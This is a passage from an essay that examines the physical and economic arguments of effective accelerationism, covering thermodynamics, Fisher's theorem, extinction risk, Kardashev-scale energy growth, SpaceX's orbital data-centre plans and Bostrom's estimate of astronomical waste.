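England's group has looked for the effect in simulations. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, particles joined and separated at random while a force shook them at a fixed frequency. They settled into structures that resonated with the shaking, much as a child on a swing moves further when someone pushes in time. These structures absorbed more energy, which helped keep them stable.

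Other simulations went the opposite way. In *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, England described particles that first absorbed a lot of energy and jumped about, then found an arrangement that absorbed much less. When the experimenters changed the frequency, the particles became disordered and had to find another quiet arrangement. England compared such systems to a mountain range with ski lifts. A lift can carry a skier over a high pass, and the skier may end up in a valley that has no lift. The skier got there by absorbing energy but no longer absorbs any.

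Carroll asked England what rule requires matter to absorb energy as fast as possible. England answered that "there is no such rule", because the outcome depends on the system and on how the outside force drives it. He added that most ways of putting energy into a living thing damage it, which is why nobody can replace a sandwich with the same amount of energy from gamma radiation.

England gave that interview in 2020, before effective accelerationism existed, so he wasn't replying to it. That year he also told the magazine Nautilus that highly dissipative histories lead to highly likely outcomes, which Verdon could cite in support of his argument. But England added that such histories sometimes lead to growing energy absorption and sometimes to its extinction. He also said that he had not yet managed to apply his ideas rigorously to living cells, even in theory, less than two years before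 Verdon and Bayeslord applied them to all of life and civilisation.

### From a dish to the universe

Their claim is also about the whole universe, and England's theory doesn't apply to that. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the derivation but points out that it requires an outside force to do work on the system. The Sun does this for the Earth. As far as anyone knows, nothing does it for the universe, which can only use up the free energy it already has.

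The theory does apply on a single planet, but the amount of heat a planet produces is a poor guide to whether it has life. Sunlight that falls on a tree ends up as heat, just as it would on bare soil. Mercury is much smaller than Earth but so much closer to the Sun that it receives about the same total amount of sunlight, which it turns into heat without any life. A tendency for matter to dissipate sunlight would therefore not favour a living planet much over a lifeless one.

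An accelerationist could answer that the argument changes beyond a planet's surface. Most sunlight misses the planets, and a Type II civilisation would catch it and turn it into low-grade heat, which otherwise might not happen for billions of years. This is correct, but a thick cloud of black dust around the Sun would do the same, and black holes would create more entropy than either. By the essay's calculation, dropping a bacterial colony's food into a black hole with the mass of a star would create more entropy than the bacteria could by eating it, however many times they divided. Someone who wanted to follow the universe's thermodynamic tendency would therefore have no reason to prefer a civilisation to a dust cloud or a black hole.

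Verdon and Bayeslord might say that they care only about energy that intelligence captures and uses. That is a much more attractive goal, but it is their own choice, since England's formula doesn't distinguish useful work from waste.

### Fisher's theorem and the market

The 2022 list also relies on Fisher's 1930 theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness, at any given moment, at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means how fast something reproduces, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

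The arithmetic does carry over to capital. In the earlier example, where half of an industry's capital grows by 10 percent a year and half by 30 percent, each half is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance is 0.01. Dividing this by the average growth factor, 1.2, gives 0.0083, which is the rise in average growth from 20 to 20.8 percent after one year. (The division is necessary because the example moves in yearly steps, while Fisher's version is continuous.)

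But Fisher's result depends on inheritance. The offspring of fast-breeding animals tend to breed fast because they have their parents' genes, whereas a firm that grew by 30 percent this year may grow by 5 percent next year. If growth rates were pure luck, the lucky firms would still hold 54 percent of the capital after a year, but average growth would stay at 20 percent. The growth of real firms falls somewhere between these two cases, and economists generally find that a firm's growth in one year only weakly predicts its growth in the next.

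Selection also uses up the variance it works on. After 30 years the faster firms would hold more than 99 percent of the capital, and average growth could rise no further without new ideas. Verdon is therefore right that an economy needs a supply of new variants, and a regulator who made every AI company work in the same way would cut off that supply. But the theorem doesn't show that more variance is always better. A rule that closed all the slower firms in the example would reduce the variance to zero and raise average growth to 30 percent at once. Verdon's objection to such a rule is that officials don't know in advance which firms to close. That objection is serious, but it is based on his views about information rather than on Fisher's theorem.

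Fitness in the theorem also means only speed of growth. A company that saves money by dumping waste in a river may outgrow its cleaner competitors, and selection will then spread the dumping. Fisher thought that a worsening environment continually offset the gains from selection, partly because each species' rivals also improve. In an equivalent race between AI companies, every developer would adapt to its market by cutting back on testing to keep up with the others, and none would end up ahead.

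### Variety when one mistake can end everything

Selection works only if some variants survive the failures, and an accident that killed everyone would eliminate the successful variants too. If 100 developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing such an accident, the total risk would be about 1 percent a year. Adding another 100 developers would increase variety but also roughly double the risk.

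A civilisation that runs a 1 percent risk of destruction each year has about a 5 percent chance of surviving 300 years (0.99 to the power of 300). Suppose one civilisation accepts that risk to grow by 3 percent a year, while another grows safely by 1 percent a year.

| After 300 years | Cautious: 1% growth, no risk | Bold: 3% growth, 1% yearly risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having survived | 100% | 5% |
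| Size of the economy if it survives | 20 times the start | 7,100 times the start |
| Average size, counting extinction as zero | 20 times | 350 times |

On average the bold civilisation is more than 17 times as rich as the cautious one, but it has almost certainly died out. If there were a hundred bold worlds and a hundred cautious ones, around five of the bold ones would survive, and together they would be far larger than all the cautious worlds combined. A later observer would see mostly bold civilisations and might well conclude that the universe favours them. But humanity has only one world, and its people would bear the loss in the 95 percent of cases that the observer never sees.

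Boldness does badly in this example because the danger never ends. If advanced AI brought a single 1 percent risk and growth was safe afterwards, survival would be 99 percent likely, and many people would accept that risk. Accelerationists can also object that no real civilisation is free of risk. Verdon's asteroid example gives this objection little support, because an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits about once in 100 million years, so the chance of one over three centuries is about three in a million. Nuclear war and engineered diseases are much better examples, and AI might protect people from them or make them worse.

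Verdon told Hsu that a society can't cut off the disastrous extremes without losing the brilliant ones. That may be true of many inventions, but a rule can leave a company free to lose all its investors' money, or to build chips on untested principles, and still forbid the few experiments that could kill people who never agreed to take part. Liability, Verdon's preferred tool, couldn't deal with an extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

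### Energy as a guide to conduct

Even if Verdon and Bayeslord were right about the physics, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help the process along. A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but explains that it is the "will of the universe" for her to die and return her nutrients to the soil. The doctor could be right about how nitrogen moves through an ecosystem, but that would be no reason to let her die.

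The Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1740 that writers on morality would describe how things are and then suddenly begin to say how they ought to be, without explaining the step. Facts don't imply an "ought" unless somebody adds a value, even one as ordinary as "suffering is bad". In the 2022 list, the added value is that people should follow the thermodynamic tendency.

The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, tried to derive ethics from energy long before Verdon. He thought energy was the basis of everything, including culture, and measured civilisation by how efficiently people turn raw energy into useful forms. In 1912 he proposed an "energetic imperative" to waste no energy and make use of it. His view was closer to Verdon's goal of more intelligence per watt than to the Kardashev scale, since an efficient civilisation might rank high on his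 measure while using little power. The sociologist Max Weber criticised him for passing off value judgements as scientific results. The imperative also turned out to be a loose guide. Before the First World War, Ostwald condemned war as a waste of energy, but in October 1914 he was one of 93 German intellectuals who signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in it.

The American mathematician Alfred Lotka argued in 1922 that natural selection increases the total flow of energy through living nature, as long as some available energy remains unused. The most efficient organisms have the advantage when the energy supply is fixed, but when there is more to capture, organisms that can tap new sources will eventually outcompete equally efficient ones that can't. Later ecologists developed this into the maximum power principle. Lotka's reasoning is a better basis for e/acc than England's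 formula because it explains why competitors that capture more energy might win.

The tendency towards faster growth has many exceptions. Some bacteria deep under the sea floor use so little energy that they may divide only once in centuries, yet they have lasted a very long time. Perunov and colleagues observe that blue whales and plankton flourish in the same ocean by entirely different means, and that it makes no sense to ask which is fitter. Lotka presented his principle as a hypothesis about nature. He wondered whether humans had been obeying such a law without knowing it, which is different from telling them to obey it.

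The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, answered the moral version in "Evolution and Ethics", an 1893 Oxford lecture against treating the struggle for existence as a model for society. He said that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist does, and that "fittest" doesn't mean "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be nothing more than lichens and microscopic algae. In his view, society makes moral progress by "combating" the cosmic process. He later compared civilisation to a garden, which exists only because a gardener keeps out the wild plants.

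Critics of Huxley replied that gardeners are part of nature too, and accelerationists could say the same. If evolution produced human beings, it also produced their sympathy and laws. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't help the case against slowing AI. A parliament that passes a safety law is as much a product of the universe as a start-up that wants to avoid one, so "follow nature" gives us no reason to support either over the other.

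England himself separates physics from morality. He told Nautilus that describing a person as a collection of atoms should not replace describing that person as a moral being.

### Why an inevitable process would need supporters

According to the LessWrong essay, a person thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, so if humanity can choose whether to grow, nature's tendency towards growth can't be very strong. Verdon has told interviewers both that progress is inevitable and that a slowdown could forfeit it, and he asks people to work for it, which they wouldn't need to do if it were inevitable.

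Marxists faced the same difficulty in the 1890s, when they predicted the collapse of capitalism while asking workers to join a party that would bring it about. The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler objected that nobody founds a party to bring about an eclipse of the Moon. The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov replied that human effort plays no part in an eclipse but is one of the causes of a revolution. A person can therefore believe an outcome is certain because enough people will work for it, and be one of those people.

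Verdon could give Plekhanov's reply, which removes the contradiction. But the outcome is then certain only because of what people will choose, and people who are still choosing can ask whether it is good. He could also say that growth is certain in the long run but its speed and winners are not, so supporters can speed it up or make sure their own country leads. But then he needs a reason for wanting growth sooner, and England's formulas give no reason to prefer a Type I civilisation in 2300 to one in 2310.

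### Do growing systems outlast the rest?

Accelerationists have a better reply that doesn't depend on the universe having a will. Verdon and Bayeslord write that, over long enough periods, a system that adapts will outperform one that stands still. Whatever we value, only societies that sustain themselves will still exist in a thousand years, and a society that gives up growth may leave the future to one that doesn't share its values. Japan had restricted foreign trade and contact for more than two centuries when an American fleet with steam warships it couldn't match forced it to open its ports in 1854. Anyone who cares about Japanese culture, democracy or human beings has reason to learn from that.

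This argument avoids Hume's is-ought problem because it starts from something people already want. If you want your civilisation to last, you need energy, and you need to keep up with anyone who might destroy you. England's work supports a modest version of the argument, since anything that builds and repairs itself has to use free energy. Hospitals and schools need it too. A policy that left civilisation permanently short of energy would be bad by almost anyone's standards.

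The fastest growth doesn't necessarily last longest. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. With plenty of lichen and no predators, the herd grew to about 6,000 by 1963, ate most of the lichen, and then starved in a severe winter. By 1966 there were 42 left. The herd had captured energy very effectively, but one that grew more slowly might have survived. Accelerationists will say that people, unlike reindeer, can invent new food. This is true, and it is the best reason to expect human growth to last longer, but it depends on what people invent and whether they survive inventing it.

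The example of Japan is also about falling behind a rival. It is a reason for a country not to slow down alone for long, but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement that slows all the leading developers together, if such an agreement can hold. Verdon doubts that it can, but his reasons are about governments and incentives, so physics can't settle the dispute.

Verdon now prefers to talk about persistence, and anyone whose goal is persistence should care more than most people about small risks of extinction. By that standard, it would be a mistake to pause AI if that left civilisation weaker against the dangers it already faces, or to launch a system that added a 1 percent chance of killing everyone without reducing other extinction risks by at least as much.

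## Would faster AI raise civilisation's energy use sooner?

To argue against slowing AI because civilisation should use more energy, accelerationists must also claim that AI would bring the extra energy and that slower AI would bring it later. How much later depends on how much AI changes the rate of growth.

### How long the climb takes

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ W, so it has to multiply its power use by 500 to reach Type I as Sagan defined it. If power use grows by a fraction g every year, the climb lasts:

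years = ln(target power / present power) / ln(1 + g)

At 2 percent a year this is 6.21 / 0.0198, or 314 years.

| Target | Years at 2% growth | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan's Type I (10¹⁶ W) | 314 | 65 | 24 |
| Verdon's Type I (2 × 10¹⁷ W) | 465 | 97 | 35 |
| The Sun's full output (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) | 1,540 | 320 | 117 |

World energy use has risen fivefold since Kardashev's time, or about 2.7 percent a year. Growth has been slower recently, so 2 percent is close to the historical rate. China's economy grew at roughly 10 percent a year in its best decades, and no large economy has ever sustained 30 percent.

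AI's own electricity use makes little difference to these figures. SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, said in its share sale prospectus that its two Colossus sites provide about a gigawatt of computing. It believes they are the largest AI training centres on Earth, but a gigawatt is only one twenty-thousandth of humanity's power use. Adding a thousand gigawatts would raise that use by 5 percent, as much as ordinary growth adds in two and a half years. Data centres have probably already pushed up electricity generation in the United States, where growth rose from 0.1 percent a year between 2008 and 2023 to a little under 3 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. But even if the whole world's energy use grew at 3 percent a year, Type I would be 210 years away.

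The accelerationist claim therefore depends on AI speeding up everything else, including the building of mines, factories and power stations. If AI raised annual growth in energy use from 2 to 30 percent, civilisation would reach Type I 290 years sooner. A slowdown that permanently prevented this increase would lose that whole gain, but one that only postponed it would have a much smaller effect. If the jump to 30 percent came a year late, energy use would keep growing by 2 percent in the meantime, and civilisation would reach Type I about 11 months later. If AI raised growth only from 2 to 2.5 percent, reaching Type I would take 252 years, and starting a year late would add about ten weeks.

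### Would AI make growth explosive?

Economies grow slowly partly because people do most of the work and the population grows slowly. If AI and robots could do all of it, factories could make more workers. Those robots could build more factories, which would make more robots, and the economy could grow as fast as its machines could copy themselves.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Barnett, expect something like this. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, they forecast an economy that doubles every year or two. They don't expect this growth soon, because they expect general AI in 2045 or later. They also find an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, implausible. Type I is nine doublings of energy use away, so if energy use grew as fast as the economy they forecast, it would reach Type I nine to 18 years after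 the boom began.

Energy use has grown slightly more slowly than economic output so far, because each unit of output takes a little less energy every year. GDP is also a poor guide to what anyone could build. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an Epoch AI essay by JS Denain and Anson Ho, asks whether humans would have spread to the stars if AI raised world output a hundredfold, and points out that we can't tell from the output figure alone.

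In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra measures the effect of AI by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. Cotra assumes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve things like batteries, materials and spacecraft. On what Cotra calls the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can't improve itself that quickly until machines have also taken over the physical work of making chips and generating power. That takes longer, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who aren't worried about AI expect no takeoff at all, and think AI might keep growth in the richest economies at 2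 percent for a while longer or add half a percentage point.

Denain and Ho find it quite plausible, as the fast view holds, that AI software would improve very quickly once AI automated AI research. But they doubt anyone knows what would follow, because almost nobody has worked out how hard the promised technologies are to build. They want researchers to choose one technology, define it exactly, state how many AI workers there are and what machines they control, and estimate how long it would take to build.

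Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double within weeks. Denain and Ho know of no one else who has done this kind of calculation in public. They defend such calculations in general with examples such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. They admit that they picked successful examples.

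Binder's result is encouraging for accelerationists because it suggests that solar panels wouldn't hold back an economy already full of robots. How long it would take to fill the economy with robots is a separate question, and faster thinking may not shorten that time much. If thinking takes up 70 percent of the time needed to develop a new machine, and building and testing take the rest, an AI that thought instantly would make development 3.3 times as fast. Any further speedup would have to come from faster building and testing.

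Cotra's view of a slowdown depends on the same question. If AI is about to deliver the technology of 2100 and soon afterwards that of 2200, she would gladly take a year or two to absorb the first before facing the second. This is awkward for accelerationists, who can promise Type I within a few decades only if takeoff is real, because a real takeoff is also the best reason to slow down. People who expect AI to add half a percentage point to growth have less to fear from it, but they can't promise rapid expansion into space either.

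### The heat limit on Earth

Waste heat would soon limit explosive growth, however intelligent AI became. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today that heat averages 0.04 W per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is too little to affect the global climate. A Type I civilisation that used 10¹⁶ W and released the heat on Earth would produce about 20 W per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly 4 W per square metre, and climate scientists expect that to warm the planet by about 3 °C. By the same ratio, the Type I civilisation's heat would warm it by around 15 °C.

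Waste heat would become a problem long before that. If energy use grew 30 percent a year, waste heat would reach 1 W per square metre in about 12 years. At 10 percent it would take 34 years, and at 2 percent 164.

Solar panels on the ground avoid most of this heating because they use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. But panels that turn a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover more than half of the planet, oceans included, to supply 10¹⁶ W. Verdon's Type I would take all the sunlight, leaving none for plants. A civilisation could get part of the way to Type I on Earth, but it would have to put most of its machines elsewhere to reach it.

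Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will become the main limit on AI in the coming decades, ahead of data and money. They still reject a halt, on grounds close to Verdon's. They would limit how fast civilisation gives off heat without capping AI's abilities. They also hope that AI will cut waste elsewhere, and point out that calculating the best routes for the world's 40,000 or so large cargo ships might take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours, while poor routes burn tens of thousands of extra tons of fuel.

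Zhu and Zhu's proposal counts against the idea that AI must move civilisation up the Kardashev scale. They expect total energy use to fall at first, as AI removes waste, and to rise later only if people use the saved energy for more AI and more production. They call this rebound a version of the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. If AI made the world richer while total energy use fell, civilisation would move down the Kardashev scale. Their curves are illustrations rather than estimates, so they don't show how long the dip would last.

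### Taking Mercury apart

Space has room for the heat and far more sunlight than Earth receives. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with collectors, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere, or a Dyson swarm if the collectors orbit separately. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how humans might build one from Mercury. They wanted to show that an advanced civilisation could easily spread between galaxies, which makes it stranger that we see no aliens. They calculated that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes to every galaxy within reach.

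Their plan relies on a feedback loop. Machines mine Mercury and launch the material, other machines turn it into solar collectors, and the collectors beam power back to the mine, which can then work faster. They make five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable energy.
2. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface.
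3. A tenth of the energy goes into lifting material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing it or is lost.
4. It takes five years to turn the material into collectors and put them in the right orbits.
5. Half of the planet's material is suitable.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, and that most of it would disappear in the last four years.

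The speed follows from a rough calculation. Sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 9,000 W per square metre, and lifting a kilogram off the planet takes nine megajoules. In five years, the first square kilometre of panels would therefore supply enough energy to lift material for about 670 square kilometres of collectors. Repeating this 670-fold growth six times would produce enough collectors to surround the Sun. The growth rate is nearly 270 percent a year, compared with 30 percent in the table.

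Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details hardly matter as long as the loop works, and they are right about most of them. By the same rough count, halving the energy supply adds only three or four years. Stretching the processing step from five years to 20 matters much more, because the swarm would then take about a century. The most important assumption is that machines can do the whole job, including building more machines, without people. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans can eventually automate any task, and they expected AI and self-copying machines to arrive within the next few millennia.

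Their schedule also has a heat problem. They mention cooling Mercury's core as a concern but don't calculate it. Taking the planet apart needs 1.8 × 10³⁰ J for lifting alone, and by their third assumption nine times as much energy goes into processing and losses. If machines released all the energy from processing and losses at the surface during the final four years, the surface would reach about 13,000 °C, more than twice as hot as the surface of the Sun. Engineers would have to do nearly all the processing in orbit. Even if they kept the heat released on the planet to a hundredth of the lifting energy and let the ground reach 700 °C, Mercury would need well over a century to radiate that heat away.

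The heat problem is a stronger objection to dismantling Mercury in 31 years than to building a Dyson swarm at all. The 31-year estimate is based on iron collectors half a millimetre thick, but Armstrong and Sandberg think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts, is more likely. The film would use about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, and the heat problem would shrink accordingly. A Dyson swarm within a century or two of full automation seems physically possible. Erdil, Cotra and the sceptics disagree about when full automation will come.

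### SpaceX's plan

Elon Musk has the most concrete plan that mentions the Kardashev scale. When he announced the purchase of xAI, he wrote that launching a million satellites as orbital data centres would be "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in Cosmic Log, 2026). The companies' mission was to "make a sentient sun", according to AFP's *Musk merges xAI into SpaceX in bid to build space data centers* (2026).

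Musk's reasoning starts from electricity. Satellites in the right orbit get almost constant sunlight and need no power grid. According to LexisNexis, he wrote that even a millionth of the Sun's energy would be more than a million times what civilisation uses now. The actual figure is about 19 million times.

Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* (2026) quotes Musk's calculation that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year. He also saw a path to launching a terawatt a year from Earth. The world put about 3,000 tons into orbit in 2025, and Musk pictured a Starship, SpaceX's reusable rocket, taking off every hour with 200 tons on board.

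Even at the larger figure of 1 terawatt (10¹² W) a year, adding the 10¹⁶ W needed for Type I would take about 10,000 years, compared with 314 years at ordinary 2 percent growth. This also assumes that the satellites never wear out. If they lasted five years, roughly as long as SpaceX's Starlink satellites, new launches would soon only replace old ones. The total would settle at 5 terawatts, raising humanity's score on Sagan's formula from 0.73 to 0.74.

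Climbing the Kardashev scale requires additions that grow over time, not constant ones. As a next step, SpaceX hopes that manufacturing on the Moon will allow computing capacity to grow by terawatts every year. In its prospectus, under the heading "Why This Matters Now", SpaceX argues that life on one planet exposes humanity to disasters it can't control, that AI makes the company's mission more urgent, and that a "perpetually expanding spacefaring civilization" would ultimately bring humanity to Type II. Musk's pay also depends partly on this goal. He holds about 302 million shares that become fully his only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and completes data centres away from Earth that can deliver "100 terawatts of compute per year", five times the power humanity uses today. Another billion shares depend on a Mars colony of at least a million people.

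SpaceX is much more cautious elsewhere in the same prospectus, where it warns investors that many of its projects involve "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist", and that the timeline for its 100-gigawatt goal may be "difficult or impossible to determine". Companies write such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they don't mean that SpaceX expects to fail, only that it won't promise a date.

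By early December 2026, SpaceX had permission but very little hardware. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio, approved up to a million data-centre satellites, under the name Starmind. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX told investors that it might launch the first satellites as early as 2028, while *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner Than You Think* (Griessel, 2026) reported in October that computing in orbit could begin by 2027. On 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin AI computers that it and SpaceX had redesigned for space, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026).

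Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. Regulators have cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, which could add about 1.5 gigawatts a year at 100 tons per flight. SpaceX says that adding 100 gigawatts a year would need thousands of launches, and Starship has reached orbit only twice. Canales also reviewed four independent cost models, which put the price of computing in orbit at between one and a half and more than three times the price on the ground. Fortune (2026) reported Musk's February estimate that orbit would be the cheapest place for computing within two to three years. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the licence, which is a reason to check the verdict, but the gap between 145 launches and thousands doesn't depend on Canales's judgement.

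Cooling a data centre in orbit is hard because a vacuum is a good insulator, as Zhu and Zhu point out, and a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Smith writes that orbital data centres don't need water because space is so cold, but they do need large radiators. An ideal panel at 60 °C radiates about 700 W per square metre from each side, so a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 70 square metres of radiator, along with nearly 300 square metres of good solar panels. To meet Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton, the radiator, solar panels and computers together must weigh no more than a ton, which is less than 3 kilograms per square metre of panel and radiator. That target is difficult, but it doesn't violate any physical law.

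### Would AI rules hold the climb back?

Musk and SpaceX don't claim that AI regulation is keeping humanity from reaching Type II. The parts of the merger statement that Satellite Markets and AFP quote are about electricity, launches and room for machines. In the prospectus, SpaceX says the main constraints on AI's growth are physical, naming chip manufacturing, data centres and power generation. Its summary of risks also lists AI law, which it says could lead to fines or force the company to change its products. SpaceX presents this as an ordinary business risk and doesn't ask for fewer rules.

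Musk has not consistently opposed slowing AI. He signed the 2023 pause letter, founded xAI the same year, and has since welcomed Amodei's plan. His support may be self-interested, since a slowdown by the leader helps those who are behind. Still, he has the most ambitious plan for climbing the Kardashev scale, and he evidently doesn't think a slowdown would end it.

The permits that matter most to his plan are for rockets and radio. SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 and received its licence within ten months. The FCC rejected petitions from Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society, and treated the effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction. The cap on launches would constrain the plan if Starship were ready to fly thousands of times a year, but a government that wanted more launches could raise the cap without changing AI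 law.

Chips are another limit. SpaceX, Tesla and Intel plan a chip project called Terafab with a long-term goal of a terawatt of computing hardware a year, but SpaceX told investors that it and Tesla had not yet settled the timelines or the spending. Putting data centres in orbit is supposed to remove the limit on power, and construction on the ground can go faster than usual when somebody pays for it. SpaceX says it got the first part of Colossus running in 122 days by converting an old factory, whereas even a 100-megawatt data centre on a new site normally takes about two years.

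A speed limit like the one in the SAFE AI Act would slow the research that might one day automate mines and factories, but companies could still launch solar panels, build power stations and run existing models. If Cotra's fast view is right and intelligence is the scarcest input, the limit would delay the rise in energy use by nearly as long as it lasted. If rockets, chips and power are scarcer, companies could keep building them during the slowdown, and the delay would be shorter. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth, the limit would hardly affect when energy use rises.

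Accelerationists have a better case on funding. Musk wrote that income from data centres in space would fund bases on the Moon and a civilisation on Mars, so a slowdown that made AI less profitable could leave less money for rockets. SpaceX's accounts give this some support. Anthropic has agreed to pay it 1.25 billion dollars a month until May 2029 for the use of its computers, although either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. That is 15 billion dollars a year, compared with SpaceX's total revenue of 18.7 billion in 2025. So far, though, SpaceX's AI division has lost money. It lost 6.4 billion dollars in 2025, while Starlink made an operating profit of 4.4 billion, so an AI slowdown might have left more money for Starship that year.

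### Is energy use a measure of progress?

Even if AI did raise energy use sooner, one could ask why that would be good. The FCC's invitation for comments on the Starmind application, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), describes the Kardashev scale in a footnote as a hypothetical way of measuring "technological advancement" by energy consumption.

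In "Energy and the Evolution of Culture" (1943), the American anthropologist Leslie White argued for energy as a measure of progress. Everything people do takes energy, he reasoned, so culture advances when they harness more of it per person or use it more efficiently. Early humans had little beyond their own muscles. Farming captured far more of the Sun's energy through crops and animals, and cities, writing and empires followed. Coal and oil then gave the industrial world another large increase in energy. White's theory explains much of history with one quantity, and it fits the experience of poor countries, where electric light, clean cooking and refrigerated vaccines all depend on having more energy.

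White counted energy per person and how efficiently it was used, while the Kardashev scale counts only total energy use. A world of 50 billion poor people could therefore outrank a world of eight billion rich ones, and a country that heated its houses with the windows open would score higher than one that insulated them. Verdon thinks energy is hard to cheat with, but anyone can raise their energy use by wasting it. His later formula for total intelligence is a better measure because it combines power with efficiency, as White did.

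Efficiency has already helped some economies grow while using less energy. Britain uses over a quarter less energy than it did in 2005, while its economy is more than a fifth larger. Part of the fall comes from importing goods that other countries use energy to make, but part comes from using energy more efficiently. An LED bulb, for example, gives the same light as an old filament bulb for about a sixth of the power.

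Accelerationists can answer that efficiency has a limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J of heat, and once engineers get near that minimum, more computing will need more power. This is a good argument for the very long run, but today's computers release many orders of magnitude more heat than the minimum, as Zhu and Zhu note.

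The Kardashev scale is an even poorer measure of welfare. The average person in Japan uses about 4.5 kilowatts, half as much as the average American, yet lives around five years longer. Extra energy helps people who have almost none far more than people who already have plenty. If all eight billion people used as much as the Japanese do, humanity's power use would be about 3.6 × 10¹³ W, which ordinary growth of 2 percent a year could supply in 30 years. That might transform life for several billion people, but it would move civilisation only from 0.73 to 0.76 on Sagan's formula.

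## What a slowdown would cost: a delay or a lost future

Many people want civilisation to climb the Kardashev scale because more power could support more people. If each of the Milky Way's 100 billion stars supported ten billion people, the galaxy would hold over 100 billion times as many as Earth does today. Accelerationists say slowing AI would squander this future, but reaching it ten years late would be a very different loss from never reaching it.

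### Bostrom's two estimates

The best-known estimate of the loss comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars are already burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people, so the people who might have lived on that energy never exist. Bostrom estimated how many such people there might be in the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, assuming it contains about 10¹³ stars.

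His larger estimate assumes that people could live as computer simulations. A computer powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds at once and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. His smaller estimate assumes biological humans, ten billion around an average star. That makes 10²³ people in the supercluster and more than ten trillion lives lost for every second of delay.

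Milan Ćirković had earlier suggested a far higher figure, at least 10⁴⁶ lives a century, by assuming that a civilisation could use all the free energy that now goes to waste. Bostrom wanted a cautious estimate and thought no known technology came close to doing this. He also left out everything beyond the supercluster, because the further away a region is, the more likely it is that another civilisation will get there first.

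These numbers measure a loss only for someone who accepts several premises. The lives must be worth living. A life that hasn't begun must count as much as one that has, so that failing to create a happy person is a loss even though nobody suffers it. Value must add up across lives, so that one more happy life is worth as much when there are already trillions. And there must be no discount for time, so that a life a million years from now counts as much as one today. Bostrom thinks people who aren't utilitarians can accept these premises too, since the same calculation applies if they value friendship, character or beauty. The premises can also be somewhat weaker. For example, the total would still be huge if only part of what makes the world good added up in this way.

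So far, Bostrom's argument favors speeding up. By his estimate, bringing space settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, more than almost any charity could save. But he then considers the chance that humanity never settles space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people alive now can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concludes that someone who accepts his premises should put all their effort into reducing existential risk, because the date of settlement hardly matters by comparison.

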